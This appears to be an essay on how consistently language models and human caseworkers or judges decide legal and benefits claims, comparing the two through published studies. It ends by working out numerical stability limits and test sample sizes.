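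Auerbach and Sobel therefore compared each judge only with others who were in court on the day of the applicant's first hearing. They used 92,218 applications filed between 2007 and 2014 in the 16 busiest courts, all from people who had applied before being assigned a judge. A statistical model used recorded facts such as nationality, language and year to estimate each judge's chance of granting a case.

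The records do not show how strong an applicant's evidence was, but any judge hearing the case would have seen it. If two judges would have reacted to it similarly, they would agree more often than the recorded facts alone imply. No case had two judges, so nobody can measure the difference, and any estimate of it depends on an assumption.

| Assumed effect of the unrecorded evidence | Estimated agreement |
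| --- | --- |
| It drives the judges' verdicts as far apart as their grant rates allow | 62.7% |
| It has no shared effect | 73.0% |
| It aligns the verdicts as much as the recorded facts do | 78.2% |
| It aligns them three times as much | 85.9% |
| It aligns them as far as the grant rates allow | 88.4% |

Auerbach and Sobel prefer the 78.2% figure and consider it a conservative estimate, since the merits of a case ought to matter at least as much as nationality or language. They conclude that the earlier criticism of the judges is largely unsupported.

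Their criticism of the method is stronger than their defence of the courts. Agreement of 78.2% means that about one applicant in five would have got a different outcome from another available judge, and even the most favourable assumption puts the share above one in nine. The analysis also covers a later period than *Refugee Roulette*, so it can't show that the Miami judges of 2000 to 2004 agreed.

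The agreement figure also includes many cases that no judge decided on the merits. Judges granted 29.6% of the applications and denied 10.3%. In the other 60.1%, the applicant withdrew or abandoned the claim, or the case closed in some other way. Auerbach and Sobel count these cases as "not granted" because an applicant who draws a harsh judge may withdraw. But agreement that a case would end without a grant is different from agreement about whether the person qualifies for asylum.

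Low grant rates raise the agreement rate further. If two judges each grant 2% of cases at random, they agree 96% of the time because both nearly always refuse. The courts with the lowest grant rates, including Atlanta at 1.72%, had the highest estimated agreement. In New York, where judges granted 55.8% of cases, agreement was only about 60%, assuming the unrecorded evidence had no shared effect. Seven of the 20 busiest judges there had grant rates at least 22 points above or below the court's average, and adjusting for the mix of cases noticeably shrank the gap for only one of them.

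The benefits office can avoid most of this dispute by giving the same claims to several caseworkers. It should publish their grant rate beside the agreement figure, because 90% agreement is unimpressive in an office that denies 95% of claims. Kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance, but Auerbach and Sobel reject it, arguing that two people reading the same file would never decide independently, so chance agreement is a strange baseline. Readers can judge the agreement for themselves if the office publishes both raw figures.

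If the office can't afford an audit, it can still look for signs of inconsistency in its caseworkers' grant rates. When claims are assigned at random and two caseworkers' grant rates differ by 30 percentage points, the two would disagree on at least 30% of claims, give or take sampling error.

### Federal judges and language models

A few experiments have given the same cases to people and to models. *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2025) reused an experiment in which 31 US federal judges had decided a simulated appeal in a war crimes case. The experiment varied whether the defendant was portrayed sympathetically and whether the lower court's ruling followed precedent. The portrayal influenced the judges' decisions. Precedent strongly affected the decisions of GPT-4o, OpenAI's 2024 model, but the portrayal did not, and the same was true of law students tested earlier. Posner and Saran tried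 several prompts to make the model decide more like a judge, but none worked.

Their follow-up, *Silicon Formalism*, used a drier question from Klerman and Spamann (2022), *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, in which 61 federal judges had 50 minutes to decide which state's law should govern a car accident. Half the versions placed the judge in Wyoming, which applies the law of the place where the accident happened. The others used South Dakota, whose more flexible standard pointed to the law of the state where both parties lived. Computertrends' *AI jako soudce* reports that the judges reached the legally correct answer 52% of the time and GPT-5 100%. Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100%, but Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 92%, o4-mini 79%, and GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Scout 50% each.

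An accuracy near 50%, like the judges' 52%, can come from consistent decisions as well as random ones. If every judge had applied the law of the place of the accident in both states, they would have agreed completely but scored 50%, because they would all have been right in Wyoming and wrong in South Dakota. *Law Matters Less Than We Thought* (Spamann and Klerman, 2023) found that judges who should have used the flexible standard did tend to follow the accident rule instead. It also found that decisions under seemingly clear rules were less predictable than expected, so the 52% reflects both bias and noise. GPT-4.1's 50% could equally come from a model that gives the same wrong answers on every run.

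A system that always gives the right answer never changes it, so GPT-5's perfect score implies consistency, but only on eight versions of one case, each with an answer the researchers treated as correct. According to *OpenAI GPT-5 surpasse les juges fédéraux dans une expérience de raisonnement juridique*, the judges were also unanimously right in two of the eight. A flexible standard also allows judges some discretion, so some of their "errors" may have been deliberate. Whether an office should want that discretion is part of the later question of whether human consistency is the right standard.

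### The order of evidence in criminal cases

In *Legal Decision Biases in GPT*, Bessis, Wills and colleagues (2026) gave people and models the same evidence in two orders. The 120 human participants, from Poland, included judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers and people with no legal training. They read six simplified real criminal cases and rated the defendant's guilt from 1 to 10. Some read the incriminating evidence first, and others read it last. Some also gave a rating after the first half of the evidence. Bessis and colleagues then ran GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 (December 2025) 720 times each on English translations.

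Everyone gave higher ratings when the incriminating evidence came last:

| | Increase with one final rating | Increase with an intermediate rating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People | 0.84 | 1.77 |
| GPT-4o | 1.23 | 1.80 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.23 | 0.60 |

GPT-4o was therefore at least as sensitive to order as the people were, while GPT-5.2 was about a third as sensitive. GPT-4o also had a fault of its own: asking it for an intermediate rating raised its final guilt rating in both orders. Telling GPT-4o to work meticulously reduced the effect of order by 0.32 points but did not remove it. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.2 barely changed the pattern of ratings, so a benefits office that reduced random variation this way would still have the order effect.

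These average shifts don't measure how far two people, or two runs, differ on the same case. Neither do the published standard deviations, because each one pools six cases of very different strength. We can make a rough estimate from the published test statistics by subtracting the differences between cases. The remaining standard deviation is about 0.65 points for GPT-5.2, 1.0 for GPT-4o and at least 2.6 for the people. On this estimate, ratings of the same case varied about four times as much among the people as among runs of GPT-5.2.

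### Emotional appeals and rules

Chun and Elkins (2026) report in *The Paradox of Robustness* that language models are 110 to 300 times more resistant than people to emotional appeals. They tested six models on nine invented cases of grade appeals, loan applications and medical triage. Each case had explicit rules, such as a minimum credit score of 680, and came with either an emotional plea or a neutral passage of similar length.

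The pleas changed the average approval rate by only 0.1 percentage points. Chun and Elkins report this as a Cohen's *h*, a measure of the difference between two proportions, of 0.003. They cite values of 0.3 to 0.8 for people. A rise in approvals from 50% to 65% would give an *h* of about 0.3.

However, no person judged any of the nine cases. The human values come from older research on framing, in which people answered different questions, so the ratio of 110 to 300 compares different tasks as well as different decision-makers. A loan officer who sees a credit score of 672 and a written minimum of 680 might also ignore a sad story.

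The average also hides considerable instability. Between the emotional and neutral versions, 759 verdicts changed, 373 from deny to approve and 386 from approve to deny. Chun and Elkins give a flip rate of 6.3%, which is 759 divided by all 12,113 responses, but each flip involves two responses, so the rate per pair is about 12.5%. That fits their figures for individual models, whose verdicts stayed the same in 80.5% to 91.6% of pairs. Since the changes nearly balance, they look more like noise than a response to the pleas, though Chun and Elkins did not report how often identical prompts produced different verdicts in the main experiment. A loan decision that changes one time in eight is a problem for applicants regardless of how the average moves.

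### Comparing one model with many people

The estimate of 0.65 points against 2.6 is also less fair than it looks. The figure for people includes lasting differences between prosecutors, defence lawyers, judges and laypeople. The figure for GPT-5.2 contains no lasting differences between deciders, because there was only one. To see what this does to a comparison, suppose that caseworker *i* would grant a certain claim with probability *p*ᵢ. If we pick two caseworkers at random from a large office, their chance of disagreeing has two parts:

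disagreement between two people = average of 2*p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ) + 2 × variance of *p*ᵢ

The rate at which two randomly chosen caseworkers disagree about a claim has two parts. The first is how often a caseworker would disagree with themselves on a second reading. The second comes from differences in caseworkers' views. If half of them would always grant the claim and half would always deny it, every caseworker is perfectly consistent, yet two chosen at random disagree half the time. When a single model decides every claim, the second part is always zero.

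The office should therefore measure both how often caseworkers disagree with each other and how often they change their own verdicts. Suppose it takes 300 past claims and has two randomly chosen caseworkers decide each one without seeing the other's verdict. They disagree on 60, or 20%. Six months later, one caseworker from each pair decides the same claim again, and the verdict changes on 27, or 9%. The model, run twice on the same 300 claims, gives different verdicts on 12, or 4%.

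The model's 4% can fairly be compared with either human rate. Comparing it with the caseworkers' 9% shows which decides more consistently, while comparing it with the 20% rate between caseworkers shows how much a claimant's result depends on luck under each system. At those rates, about 2,000 of the office's 10,000 claimants a month would now get the other verdict from a different caseworker, and about 400 would get it from a second run of the model.

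The remaining 11 percentage points come from caseworkers' lasting differences of opinion. Delegation would stop those differences from affecting claimants, but it would not settle which caseworkers were right. If the model consistently decides such claims wrongly, it is biased, and no measure of consistency will reveal that. An office that split its claims between two models would have to compare them with each other, as it does its caseworkers.

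With 300 claims, a measured inconsistency rate of 20% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 15% to 25%, so a small difference between the people and the model could be due to chance. Both must also be tested on the same claims, because a sample made up mostly of borderline cases will make any decision-maker look erratic. If the office includes extra borderline cases to study them, it should reweight the results to match its normal mix of claims.

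Testing people with altered versions of a claim is harder than testing a model, because a caseworker who reads the same file with the doctor's letter moved to the front will probably remember the first version. Researchers usually avoid this by giving each version to a different group, as in the Polish study, but that measures only the average shift and would miss changes that cancel out, like the 759 in the loan, grading and triage cases. To measure a human flip rate, the office has to give the same caseworker the altered claim months later and compare the share of verdicts that change with the 9% that changed when nothing had been altered.

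Caseworkers may also take more care when they know they are being tested. The office could reduce this effect by mixing copies of past claims, with names and dates changed, into the normal workload, after telling staff that it will do this from time to time. If caseworkers will later review the model's verdicts, the office should measure their consistency in that role separately, because seeing a recommendation first may change how they decide.

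## Whether matching human consistency is enough

In the benefits office's audit, two caseworkers disagreed on 20% of claims, while the model changed its own verdict on only 4%. A manager could get from these figures to delegation in a few steps, which make up the parity argument:

1. People now decide these claims inconsistently.
2. The model is no less consistent than they are, and no less accurate.
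3. Replacing a decider with one that is no less consistent and no less accurate makes nobody worse off.
4. The office may therefore delegate the claims.

Volokh (2019), a law professor, argues in *Chief Justice Robots* that an AI judge need only match the average person it would replace, a standard he calls the "Ordinary Schlub Criterion". An AI candidate for a supreme court would therefore have to match experienced appellate judges. Coglianese and Lai (2022), in *Algorithm v. Algorithm*, similarly argue that because government officials get tired and have prejudices, the question is whether people or software would do the particular job better. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein go further in a passage from *Noise* quoted in *Do We Hold Algorithms To Higher Standards Than Humans?*. They want algorithms to do better than real judges on a combination of accuracy, noise and fairness.

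Volokh's test would not detect instability. He would give ten tasks to the computer and to ten average performers, and have a panel of experts grade the work without knowing who produced it. For legal opinions, the experts would grade how persuasive each one is. A model that writes persuasive opinions would pass even if it would argue just as persuasively for the other side on its next run. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's legal expert read pairs of such opposing answers and found nothing unsound in either. A test of whether a model matches humans therefore has to give the model each task more than once.

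### Testing the premises

The human audits leave little doubt that people are inconsistent, but the economist John Kay questions whether their disagreements are errors. In a *Book Review* (2021) of *Noise*, he argues that no single sentence is correct for a given criminal. Sentencing aims at deterrence, retribution, reform and preventing further crimes, and two judges can legitimately weigh these aims differently. His objection is weaker for disability benefits, where the law sets a test and anyone who meets it is entitled to the money. Still, if the test includes a phrase like "substantially limited", two careful caseworkers may read it differently. Some of the 20% is then not error, although the claimant's income still depends on which caseworker decides the claim.

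It is easier to show that a model is consistent than that it is accurate. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three people and three language models rated legal reasoning about cases from the European Court of Human Rights. On comprehensiveness, agreement was 0.41 among the models and 0.09 among the people, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But each model's ratings correlated only weakly with the human consensus, at 0.16 to 0.33. Some of that weakness comes from the low agreement among the people, which would limit even a judge that perfectly tracked their shared view to a correlation of about 0.5 with their average, but the models were still well below that limit.

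Agreement with people can also mislead. In *EuroExec* (2026), a study of business decisions, a model's scores correlated better with the human evaluators' scores than the evaluators' scores did with each other. The correlation was stronger because the model spread its scores more widely, overrating the best answers and underrating the worst, so it doesn't prove that the model judged as well as the evaluators.

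A model may also match human reviewers on one set of cases but not on another. *BenGER* (2026) compared model graders with human reviewers on answers to German legal problems. The main grader's marks differed from the reviewers' average by only 0.01 points overall, while the reviewers' own marks for the same answer typically spanned 23.9 points. Measured against a single expert's marks, the same grader passed a statistical test for replacing a human reviewer on answers written by people but failed it on answers written by language models. A benefits office's model might likewise match human reviewers on old letters that claimants wrote themselves, then stop matching them once claimants began using chatbots.

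The claim that nobody is worse off is the weakest of the premises. Suppose the caseworkers and the model each get 1,000 of the month's 10,000 claims wrong, but the model has particular trouble with chronic pain:

| Claims | Wrong verdicts by caseworkers | Wrong verdicts by the model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 500 based on chronic pain | 50 (10%) | 300 (60%) |
| 9,500 others | 950 (10%) | 700 (7.4%) |
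| All 10,000 | 1,000 (10%) | 1,000 (10%) |

The model and the human reviewers are equally accurate overall, and the model may well be more consistent. But a claimant with chronic pain is six times as likely to get a wrong verdict from the model as from a human reviewer. For the premise to hold, the model must be at least as accurate as the reviewers for each kind of claimant, and an office that reports only overall accuracy can't know whether it is.

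Even if an AI matched the consistency of human caseworkers, some people would lose a benefit that a caseworker would have granted, and others would gain one that a caseworker would have denied. That is a poor reason to reject delegation, because the same thing happens whenever one caseworker retires and another takes over the files.

### Reasons to demand more than parity

The chronic-pain claimants also gain nothing by reapplying to a model with a fixed leaning, whereas someone wrongly refused by one caseworker may do better with another. Volokh accepts that a single program's faults would spread further than any judge's because it would handle far more cases, but he replies that human faults recur too, since judges share a culture, an education and a route to appointment. The office can also correct a model once for everybody and reopen the 300 claims, which is much quicker than retraining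 hundreds of caseworkers. But somebody has to find the fault first, and Volokh concedes that people know roughly what mistakes human judges make and have less idea what to expect from a machine.

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, argue that critics hold AI to an unrealistically high standard of transparency, since people can't fully explain their decisions either. The philosopher Scott Hill replies in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics* that human thinking, though hidden, is similar from one person to the next and has a long record, while AI systems change quickly and may find new ways to discriminate. He cares about how "stable, uniform, and safe" a class of deciders is.

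The human audits weaken part of this argument, since caseworkers who disagree on one claim in five are hardly uniform in their verdicts. At most, they make the same kinds of mistakes. Hill also accepts that the difference might disappear if there were only one kind of AI, it changed slowly, and people had watched it for a long time. An office can partly meet these conditions by keeping one model version and studying its decisions, but it has to start again whenever it changes the model.

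The risk of exploitation is a better reason for a stricter standard. If each wording of a weak claim has an independent 10% chance of success, someone who can try ten wordings has a 65% chance of at least one grant (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Volokh expects litigants to test thousands of versions of a case if they can run the program themselves. He points out that wealthy litigants already rehearse before mock juries and hire lawyers whom the judge likes. But nobody can rehearse a thousand times before the caseworker who will decide their claim. A model that claimants can run themselves would therefore be easier to exploit than a caseworker with the same flip rate.

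The office could limit each person to one application in a given period, but an adviser might rent the same commercial model and test different wordings on it. This would be easier if the model always gave the same verdict on the same text, because a wording that worked once would always work again. Keeping the system private would make such testing harder, but it would also prevent outside groups from checking the system for bias.

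The office shouldn't want a model that ignores everything claimants write. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, argue that a fair hearing requires a decision-maker whom either side could persuade, but who doesn't simply follow the more skilful advocate. If a claimant's second letter explains why a doctor's report is out of date, the model may be right to change its verdict. The stricter standard should apply to rewording that adds no new fact or argument.

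Instability is also easier to measure and reduce in a model than in staff, because the office can rerun a claim at once instead of waiting months for a caseworker to forget it. An office that could easily halve its model's instability therefore has less excuse for tolerating it than for tolerating the same rate among its staff.

However, this is more a reason to keep improving the model after delegation than a reason to wait. At the audit's rates, delaying delegation by a year to perfect the model would leave 19,200 more people with a verdict that depended on luck. But the delay may be worth it if the model is less accurate for some group of claimants.

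The last argument for a stricter standard is that a person can answer questions. A claimant's lawyer can ask a caseworker why they discounted a doctor's letter and hold them to the answer in the next similar case. A model asked the same question writes new text, which may not describe what produced the verdict. People also invent explanations afterwards, as Zerilli and colleagues would reply, but officials can be accountable without perfect insight into their own minds, because they have to defend the reasons they state and may face consequences if those reasons are bad. The office can keep much of this accountability by making a named official responsible for the reasons in each decision letter.

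In *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024) argues that even an accurate AI judge would be unacceptable, because it would draw its verdicts from correlations in patterns of text, and a valid judgment has to rest on reasons of the right kind. Volokh, by contrast, holds that only the output matters. If Ebrahimi Afrouzi is right, no degree of stability would be enough, so his argument bears on whether to delegate at all but does not help to set a stability standard.

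### Reasons to accept less than parity

Some instability may be harmless because either verdict is defensible. Suttle and Lillis distinguish easy legal questions, on which competent deciders should always reach the same answer, from hard ones on which experts disagree. If a model gave inconsistent verdicts only on hard questions, each claimant would get a reasonable decision either way.

A model can give different verdicts in different runs even when the claim is easy. It may misread a form that any caseworker would understand, or every claim may carry a small risk of a stray verdict, as in the office where each one had a 2% chance of going the other way. The benefits office can check by giving the split claims to experienced caseworkers and asking whether they would defend both verdicts. If the caseworkers all think a claim is plainly valid, the model's split verdicts don't justify denying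 it.

The other argument is that accuracy matters more than repeatability. Suppose one model gives the same verdict on every run and gets 1,000 claims wrong each month. A second model effectively decides 800 claims by coin toss, getting about 400 of them wrong, and gets another 300 wrong on every run. It is less stable, but it gets about 300 fewer claims wrong. An office choosing between them should generally choose the second, after checking whom the errors affect.

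The two qualities are connected, though. If a claim has only one right answer and two runs disagree, one of the runs must be wrong. The average error rate is therefore at least half the rerun disagreement rate. A model whose reruns disagree on 4% of claims must get at least 2% wrong on average, or 200 a month in this office.

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) suggests that the choice of model judge may do more damage than random changes in one judge's verdicts. Its judges agreed with themselves 86% of the time but with each other only 76% of the time. In a benefits office, the choice of AI supplier could therefore affect more claimants than rerunning the same model would.

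### Like cases alike

The arguments so far have been that instability leads to errors or lets people exploit the system. There are also legal and ethical objections to instability itself. If two people with the same condition and the same evidence apply for a benefit on the same day and only one gets it, the other has a complaint even if either verdict would have been reasonable.

Guintchev, Joosten and colleagues (2025) simplify the relevant European principles in *Specification languages for computational laws versus basic legal principles*. Consistency, which they place under legal certainty, requires that substantially identical cases have the same legal outcome. The ban on arbitrariness forbids public authorities from making decisions that lack a sufficient basis, are disproportionate or manifestly wrong, or have inadequate reasons. The duty to give reasons requires the authority to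 explain the law and facts behind its decision so that the person affected can contest it. They wrote these definitions with conventional software in mind and excluded decisions that involve discretion.

An unstable model can satisfy one of these principles while violating another. It might refuse a borderline claim in a letter that cites the right rule and weighs the evidence sensibly. On its own, that decision has a basis and comes with reasons, so it may not be arbitrary by this definition. But if the model grants an identical claim, it violates the requirement of consistency. The stated reasons also omit an important factor, the chance event that tipped the verdict.

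The caseworkers' verdicts differ more often than the model's, so consistency does not automatically favour the caseworkers. In the early 1970s the US judge Marvin Frankel attacked this kind of variation between judges. *Impersonal Rules vs Discretion and Kadi Justice*, by Heller, reproduces a passage of *Noise* in which Frankel calls for impersonal rules "applicable across the board, binding on judges as well as everyone else". By that standard the model is an improvement. But the principle is that like cases should be treated alike, which is stricter than treating them alike more often than before. The office therefore has a reason to reduce the 4% even though the model is already more consistent than its staff.

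A perfectly repeatable system could still be arbitrary. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2025) reviews research on models that perform equally well overall but give conflicting predictions about the same person. Developers choose among such models partly through decisions with no principled basis, such as which random number starts the training. A claimant might lose because of that number, and rerunning the finished model would not reveal it. Ganesh and colleagues consider such conflicts potentially harmful in medicine and law, but not always bad.

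### What removing noise can cost

Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein devote the last part of *Noise* to objections to their own programme. Removing noise costs money and can introduce new errors. People may feel that a rigid process treats them as "cogs" (a word SuperSummary quotes from the book) and denies them a real hearing. Fixed rules can preserve outdated values, and clear rules show people how to comply while defeating their purpose. According to strategy+business' *How noisy is your company*, the book considers seven objections and still concludes that noise reduction is a "worthy and even an urgent goal".

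Resistance from decision-makers can also undo gains in consistency. Kahneman told Nesterak that when the US sentencing guidelines stopped being mandatory in 2005, noise returned to roughly its old level and the judges were happier.

Several critics think the book gives the objections too little weight. Kay argues that disagreement lets the law develop, and that a judge without discretion "would still be implementing the law of Hammurabi". He also thinks people want someone to treat them as individuals, and recalls that public anger made the British government drop an exam-grading algorithm within days during the covid pandemic. Norton, a US bankruptcy judge, quotes Posner and Saran, who similarly see it as a strength that human judges can depart from rules that would produce a bad outcome. Arnold Kling, writing for Econlib, sees a conflict in the book's advice, because tight rules may drive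 away the open-minded judges it recommends recruiting.

These are good defences of disagreement between people, but they do little to justify a model that changes its verdict on a rerun. A judge who departs from a rule has a reason that other judges can read, criticise and adopt. When a model grants a disability claim on one run and refuses it on the next, the change doesn't reflect a new idea about disability. Kay compares human variation to evolution, but evolution also needs selection, and an office that never checks which verdicts turned out well has no basis for selecting among them. Kay himself calls it intolerable for judges to be harsher before lunch than after.

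The critics' arguments apply more strongly to replacing many caseworkers with one stable model. That would end the disagreements about what "substantially limited" means, including those that might have led the office to a better reading. To keep some of the benefit of disagreement, the office could let caseworkers challenge the model's reading of the rule, and it could publish the reasons for any change. Kling also suggests working earlier in the process. In this office, that might mean improving the medical form so that fewer claims arrive ambiguous.

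Michael Blastland makes a more technical objection in Prospect's *Signal failure* (2021). The error equation counts errors in both directions equally, but in practice they rarely do equal harm. *Noise* itself gives the example of a lift manufacturer, for whom underestimating the maximum load is costly and overestimating it is catastrophic. If everyone's judgments converge on the more harmful side, the result can be worse than if they had continued to vary.

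### Three decisions

Suppose a city uses a language model to decide appeals against parking fines. Matching human consistency may be enough here, because a wrong verdict costs the driver a modest sum that the city can refund, provided the model is accurate for each common type of appeal and drivers can easily ask a person to review the verdict. The greater danger is that a delivery company with hundreds of fines a month can learn which phrases win and use them in every appeal. The city should therefore care more about how often the verdict flips when an appeal is reworded than about how often it flips when the same appeal is rerun. It should also check for recurring errors, such as misreading the signs on one street, because it can't refund a fine unless someone discovers the mistake.

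Errors in disability benefit decisions are harder to put right. The office can repay the missing money after a successful appeal, but that won't restore a home the claimant lost while waiting.

In an emergency department, the two possible errors have very different costs. Suppose a patient's symptoms suggest a 20% chance of a condition that needs urgent care. Treating a non-urgent patient as urgent costs one unit of harm, because others wait longer, and missing an urgent patient costs 20. The expected harm is then:

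| How the system rates such patients | Expected harm per patient |
| --- | --- |
| Always urgent | 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 |
| Urgent half the time | (0.8 + 4) / 2 = 2.4 |
| Never urgent | 0.2 × 20 = 4 |

Making the coin-toss system consistent could cut the harm by two thirds or raise it by two thirds, depending on which verdict it always gives. Blastland's objection is therefore right for triage, and a hospital that compared only consistency could choose the more dangerous system. The hospital should compare how many urgent patients the nurses and the model each miss. When the model's runs disagree, the safer default is to treat the patient as urgent until a nurse has examined them. Nurses can also correct some mistakes by rechecking people in the waiting room, unless a patient deteriorates too quickly.

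High stakes aren't always a reason to delay, however. Sunstein told Thought Economics that when lives are at risk, the moral case for an algorithm that reduces human noise and bias becomes very strong. If the model misses fewer urgent patients than the nurses do, a hospital that waits to use it until its verdicts never vary will lose patients it could have saved.

The parity argument applies much less well to a recommendation to launch a military strike. A model might read intelligence reports and recommend whether to attack a vehicle that may be carrying fighters or a family. Human analysts disagree about such reports too, so a commander might accept a model that is more consistent than they are. But the commander would have little evidence that the model is as accurate as the analysts, because there are few comparable cases and it may be impossible to establish after a strike who was in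 the vehicle. The enemy also has a strong incentive to plant misleading reports. Volokh expects military AI to have exploitable faults, and hopes that the armed forces' concern for security will lead to solutions.

An appeal can't reverse a death, so any error has to be corrected before the strike. If a model recommends attacking on six runs and holding fire on four, the commander shouldn't treat the majority as permission to attack. Holding fire usually leaves the choice open until better information arrives, so disagreement between runs should count in favour of holding fire. Even ten matching recommendations would be weak evidence that the recommendation is right, since all ten could repeat the same misreading of one report.

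Waiting can also have irreversible consequences, as when a missile is approaching a city. A commander with only seconds to act might reasonably rely on an automated defence that has performed well in extensive tests. That is a reason to test such a system thoroughly in advance, but the same reasoning doesn't apply to a planned strike when people have time to examine the evidence.

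## Setting a numerical stability requirement

The benefits office has good reasons to hold its model to a stricter standard than its caseworkers, who disagree with each other on 20% of claims. To enforce that standard on a supplier, it needs a numerical limit it can test the model against. It can calculate this limit from the number of claims, the harm an unlucky refusal does, and how often someone corrects such a refusal in time.

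### From harm to a rate

A verdict is run-dependent if a second run would have reversed it. Suppose the office will accept at most one person a month suffering lasting harm, such as losing a home, because of a run-dependent refusal, and that appeals and new applications prevent lasting harm in nine in ten of these cases. The office can then tolerate ten run-dependent refusals a month. Grants and refusals are equally common among run-dependent verdicts, because a grant followed by a refusal is exactly as likely as a refusal followed by a grant. The office can therefore tolerate 20 run-dependent verdicts a month, which is a rerun disagreement rate of 0.2% if it decides 10,000 claims a month.

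The general formula is:

tolerated rate = *H* / (*N* × ½ × *u*)

Here *H* is the number of lasting harms the office will accept in a month, *N* is the number of decisions, and *u* is the share of run-dependent refusals that nobody puts right in time. The same formula gives very different answers elsewhere (all the inputs are invented):

| Decision | Decisions a month | Unlucky verdicts not put right | Accepted harms | Tolerated rate |
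| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Parking appeals | 2,000 | 1 in 2 | 20 a month | 4% |
| Disability benefits | 10,000 | 1 in 10 | 1 a month | 0.2% |
| Emergency triage | 5,000 | 1 in 10 | 1 a year | 0.03% |

The share *u* is the hardest of these to estimate. Appeal records will understate it, since most people who lose by bad luck never appeal. The office could instead contact a random sample of refused claimants a year later. If it found that one in five suffered lasting harm instead of one in ten, the tolerated rate would halve to 0.1%.

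One objection to including volume is that the limit tightens as an office grows, even though no individual claimant is in more danger. If the office grew to 100,000 claims a month and still accepted only one lasting harm, its limit would fall to 0.02%. I think some tightening is fair, because a clearer rule takes about as much work to write for 100,000 claimants as for 10,000 and helps ten times as many people. But low volume shouldn't excuse a high rate. With 500 claims a month, the formula would permit a rate of 4%, and each claimant would face 20 times the risk of one at an office with 10,000 claims. A second limit on the rate itself, whatever the volume, would prevent this.

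To meet the 0.2% limit, the office's model could keep only 40 of the 800 claims that it decides by coin toss, and the office would have to decide the other 760 another way. The office could start with a looser limit and set a date for reaching 0.2%.

The requirement also has to cover flip rates on reworded claims. A supplier could bring the rerun disagreement rate to zero by storing each verdict and returning it whenever the same text came in again, but this wouldn't help a claimant who phrased a sentence differently. At a limit of 0.2%, a good system could fail because a few rewrites changed the facts of a claim, so people would have to check for such changes in every pair of claims that got different verdicts.

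### How many test cases the office needs

If the office runs a random sample of claims twice and no verdict changes, the true rate of changed verdicts could still be above zero. Surgeons face the same problem when they report an operation with no complications so far. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends a simple formula called the rule of three. If an event hasn't happened in *n* cases, and *n* is more than 30, the upper 95% limit on its rate is 3/*n*.

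The 3 comes from the chance of seeing no change in *n* cases. If the true rate is *r*, that chance is (1 − *r*)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−*rn*) when *r* is small. That chance falls to 5% when *rn* is about 3. To show that the rate is below 0.2%, the office therefore needs 3/0.002 = 1,500 claims with no change.

The 1,500 claims have to be different from one another. Running 100 claims 15 times each would reveal a lot about those 100 but little about the rest. If the verdicts on 40 of the month's 10,000 claims were equally likely to go either way, a random sample of 100 would miss all 40 about two times in three.

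The samples commonly recommended for testing language models are far smaller. Commey (2026), in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, proposes 100 examples as a practical lower bound for early-stage applications, and larger samples where the risk is higher. A hundred examples can show that a new prompt has broken something. But if none of the 100 verdicts changed, the true rate of change could still be 3%, or 300 claimants a month.

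The 1,500-claim test protects claimants well, but it is hard on suppliers. A system with a true rate of 0.1%, half the limit, would get through 1,500 claims without a change only 22% of the time. A larger test can allow a few changes and still give the same 95% assurance:

| Changes allowed | Claims needed | Chance that a system with a true rate of 0.1% passes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1,500 | 22% |
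| 2 | 3,150 | 39% |
| 5 | 5,260 | 57% |
| 10 | 8,480 | 77% |

The office must choose a row before testing starts. If a supplier could retake the 1,500-claim test until its system passed, a system exactly at the limit would have a 23% chance of passing within five attempts.

*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that cautious upper limits like these can backfire when fed into later calculations, and that it is better to start from what one already knows and carry the full range of uncertainty forward. After 1,500 clean claims, the upper limit is 20 run-dependent verdicts a month, but the best estimate is about seven if we start by treating every possible rate as equally likely, and about three under another common starting assumption also meant to be neutral. An office deciding how many appeal staff to hire should use an estimate like these, informed by how similar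 models have performed. It should still use the upper limit to decide whether a system passes, because that protects against a bad system that got lucky.

### The worst-affected group

An average rate of 0.2% can hide a much higher rate in one group. Suppose all 20 run-dependent verdicts fall among the 500 claims a month that rest on chronic pain. The rate for those claims is then 4%, and it is zero for the rest. A random sample of 1,500 claims would include only about 75 from this group. Even if none of those 75 verdicts changed, the rule of three would give an upper limit of 4% for the group's rate.

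The requirement should therefore apply to each important group of claims separately. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug-safety methods, notes that the rule of three works for subgroups such as age bands, with *n* as the size of the subgroup. To show a rate below 0.2% for chronic pain, the office needs 1,500 chronic-pain claims, or three months' worth. A condition with 50 claims a month would take two and a half years to reach that number. For groups that small, the office could settle for showing a rate below 1%, which takes 300 claims, or keep the claims with caseworkers.

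If a system has to pass in every group, testing more groups makes a good system more likely to fail, without making it easier for a bad one to pass. A system with a true change rate of 0.02% in every group would pass a 1,500-claim test that allows no changes 74% of the time, but it would pass all ten such tests only 5% of the time. The office should choose a few groups in advance, based on where its caseworkers see difficult claims, and use larger samples that allow some changes.

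### A separate requirement for accuracy

A system that refused every claim would pass all of these tests. A strict stability limit could even reduce accuracy, because a supplier could meet it by instructing the model to refuse any doubtful claim.

Professional examiners face the same problem and measure consistency and accuracy separately. *Estimating the Consistency and Accuracy of Classifications Based on Composite Scores* (Livingston and Lewis, 1993) gives a method for estimating both from a single sitting of an exam. Song, Sares and colleagues checked separate methods for accuracy and consistency on the exams that certify American internists, where a wrong result may endanger patients or damage a candidate's career.

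Factories go further and set different limits for the two kinds of error. SPC for Excel's *Attribute Gage R&R Studies Part 2* (2010) reports guidelines from the Automotive Industry Action Group (AIAG), an American trade body, for inspectors who pass or fail parts:

| | Acceptable | Unacceptable |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Parts that get the same verdict every time | over 90% | under 80% |
| Faulty parts passed | under 2% | over 5% |
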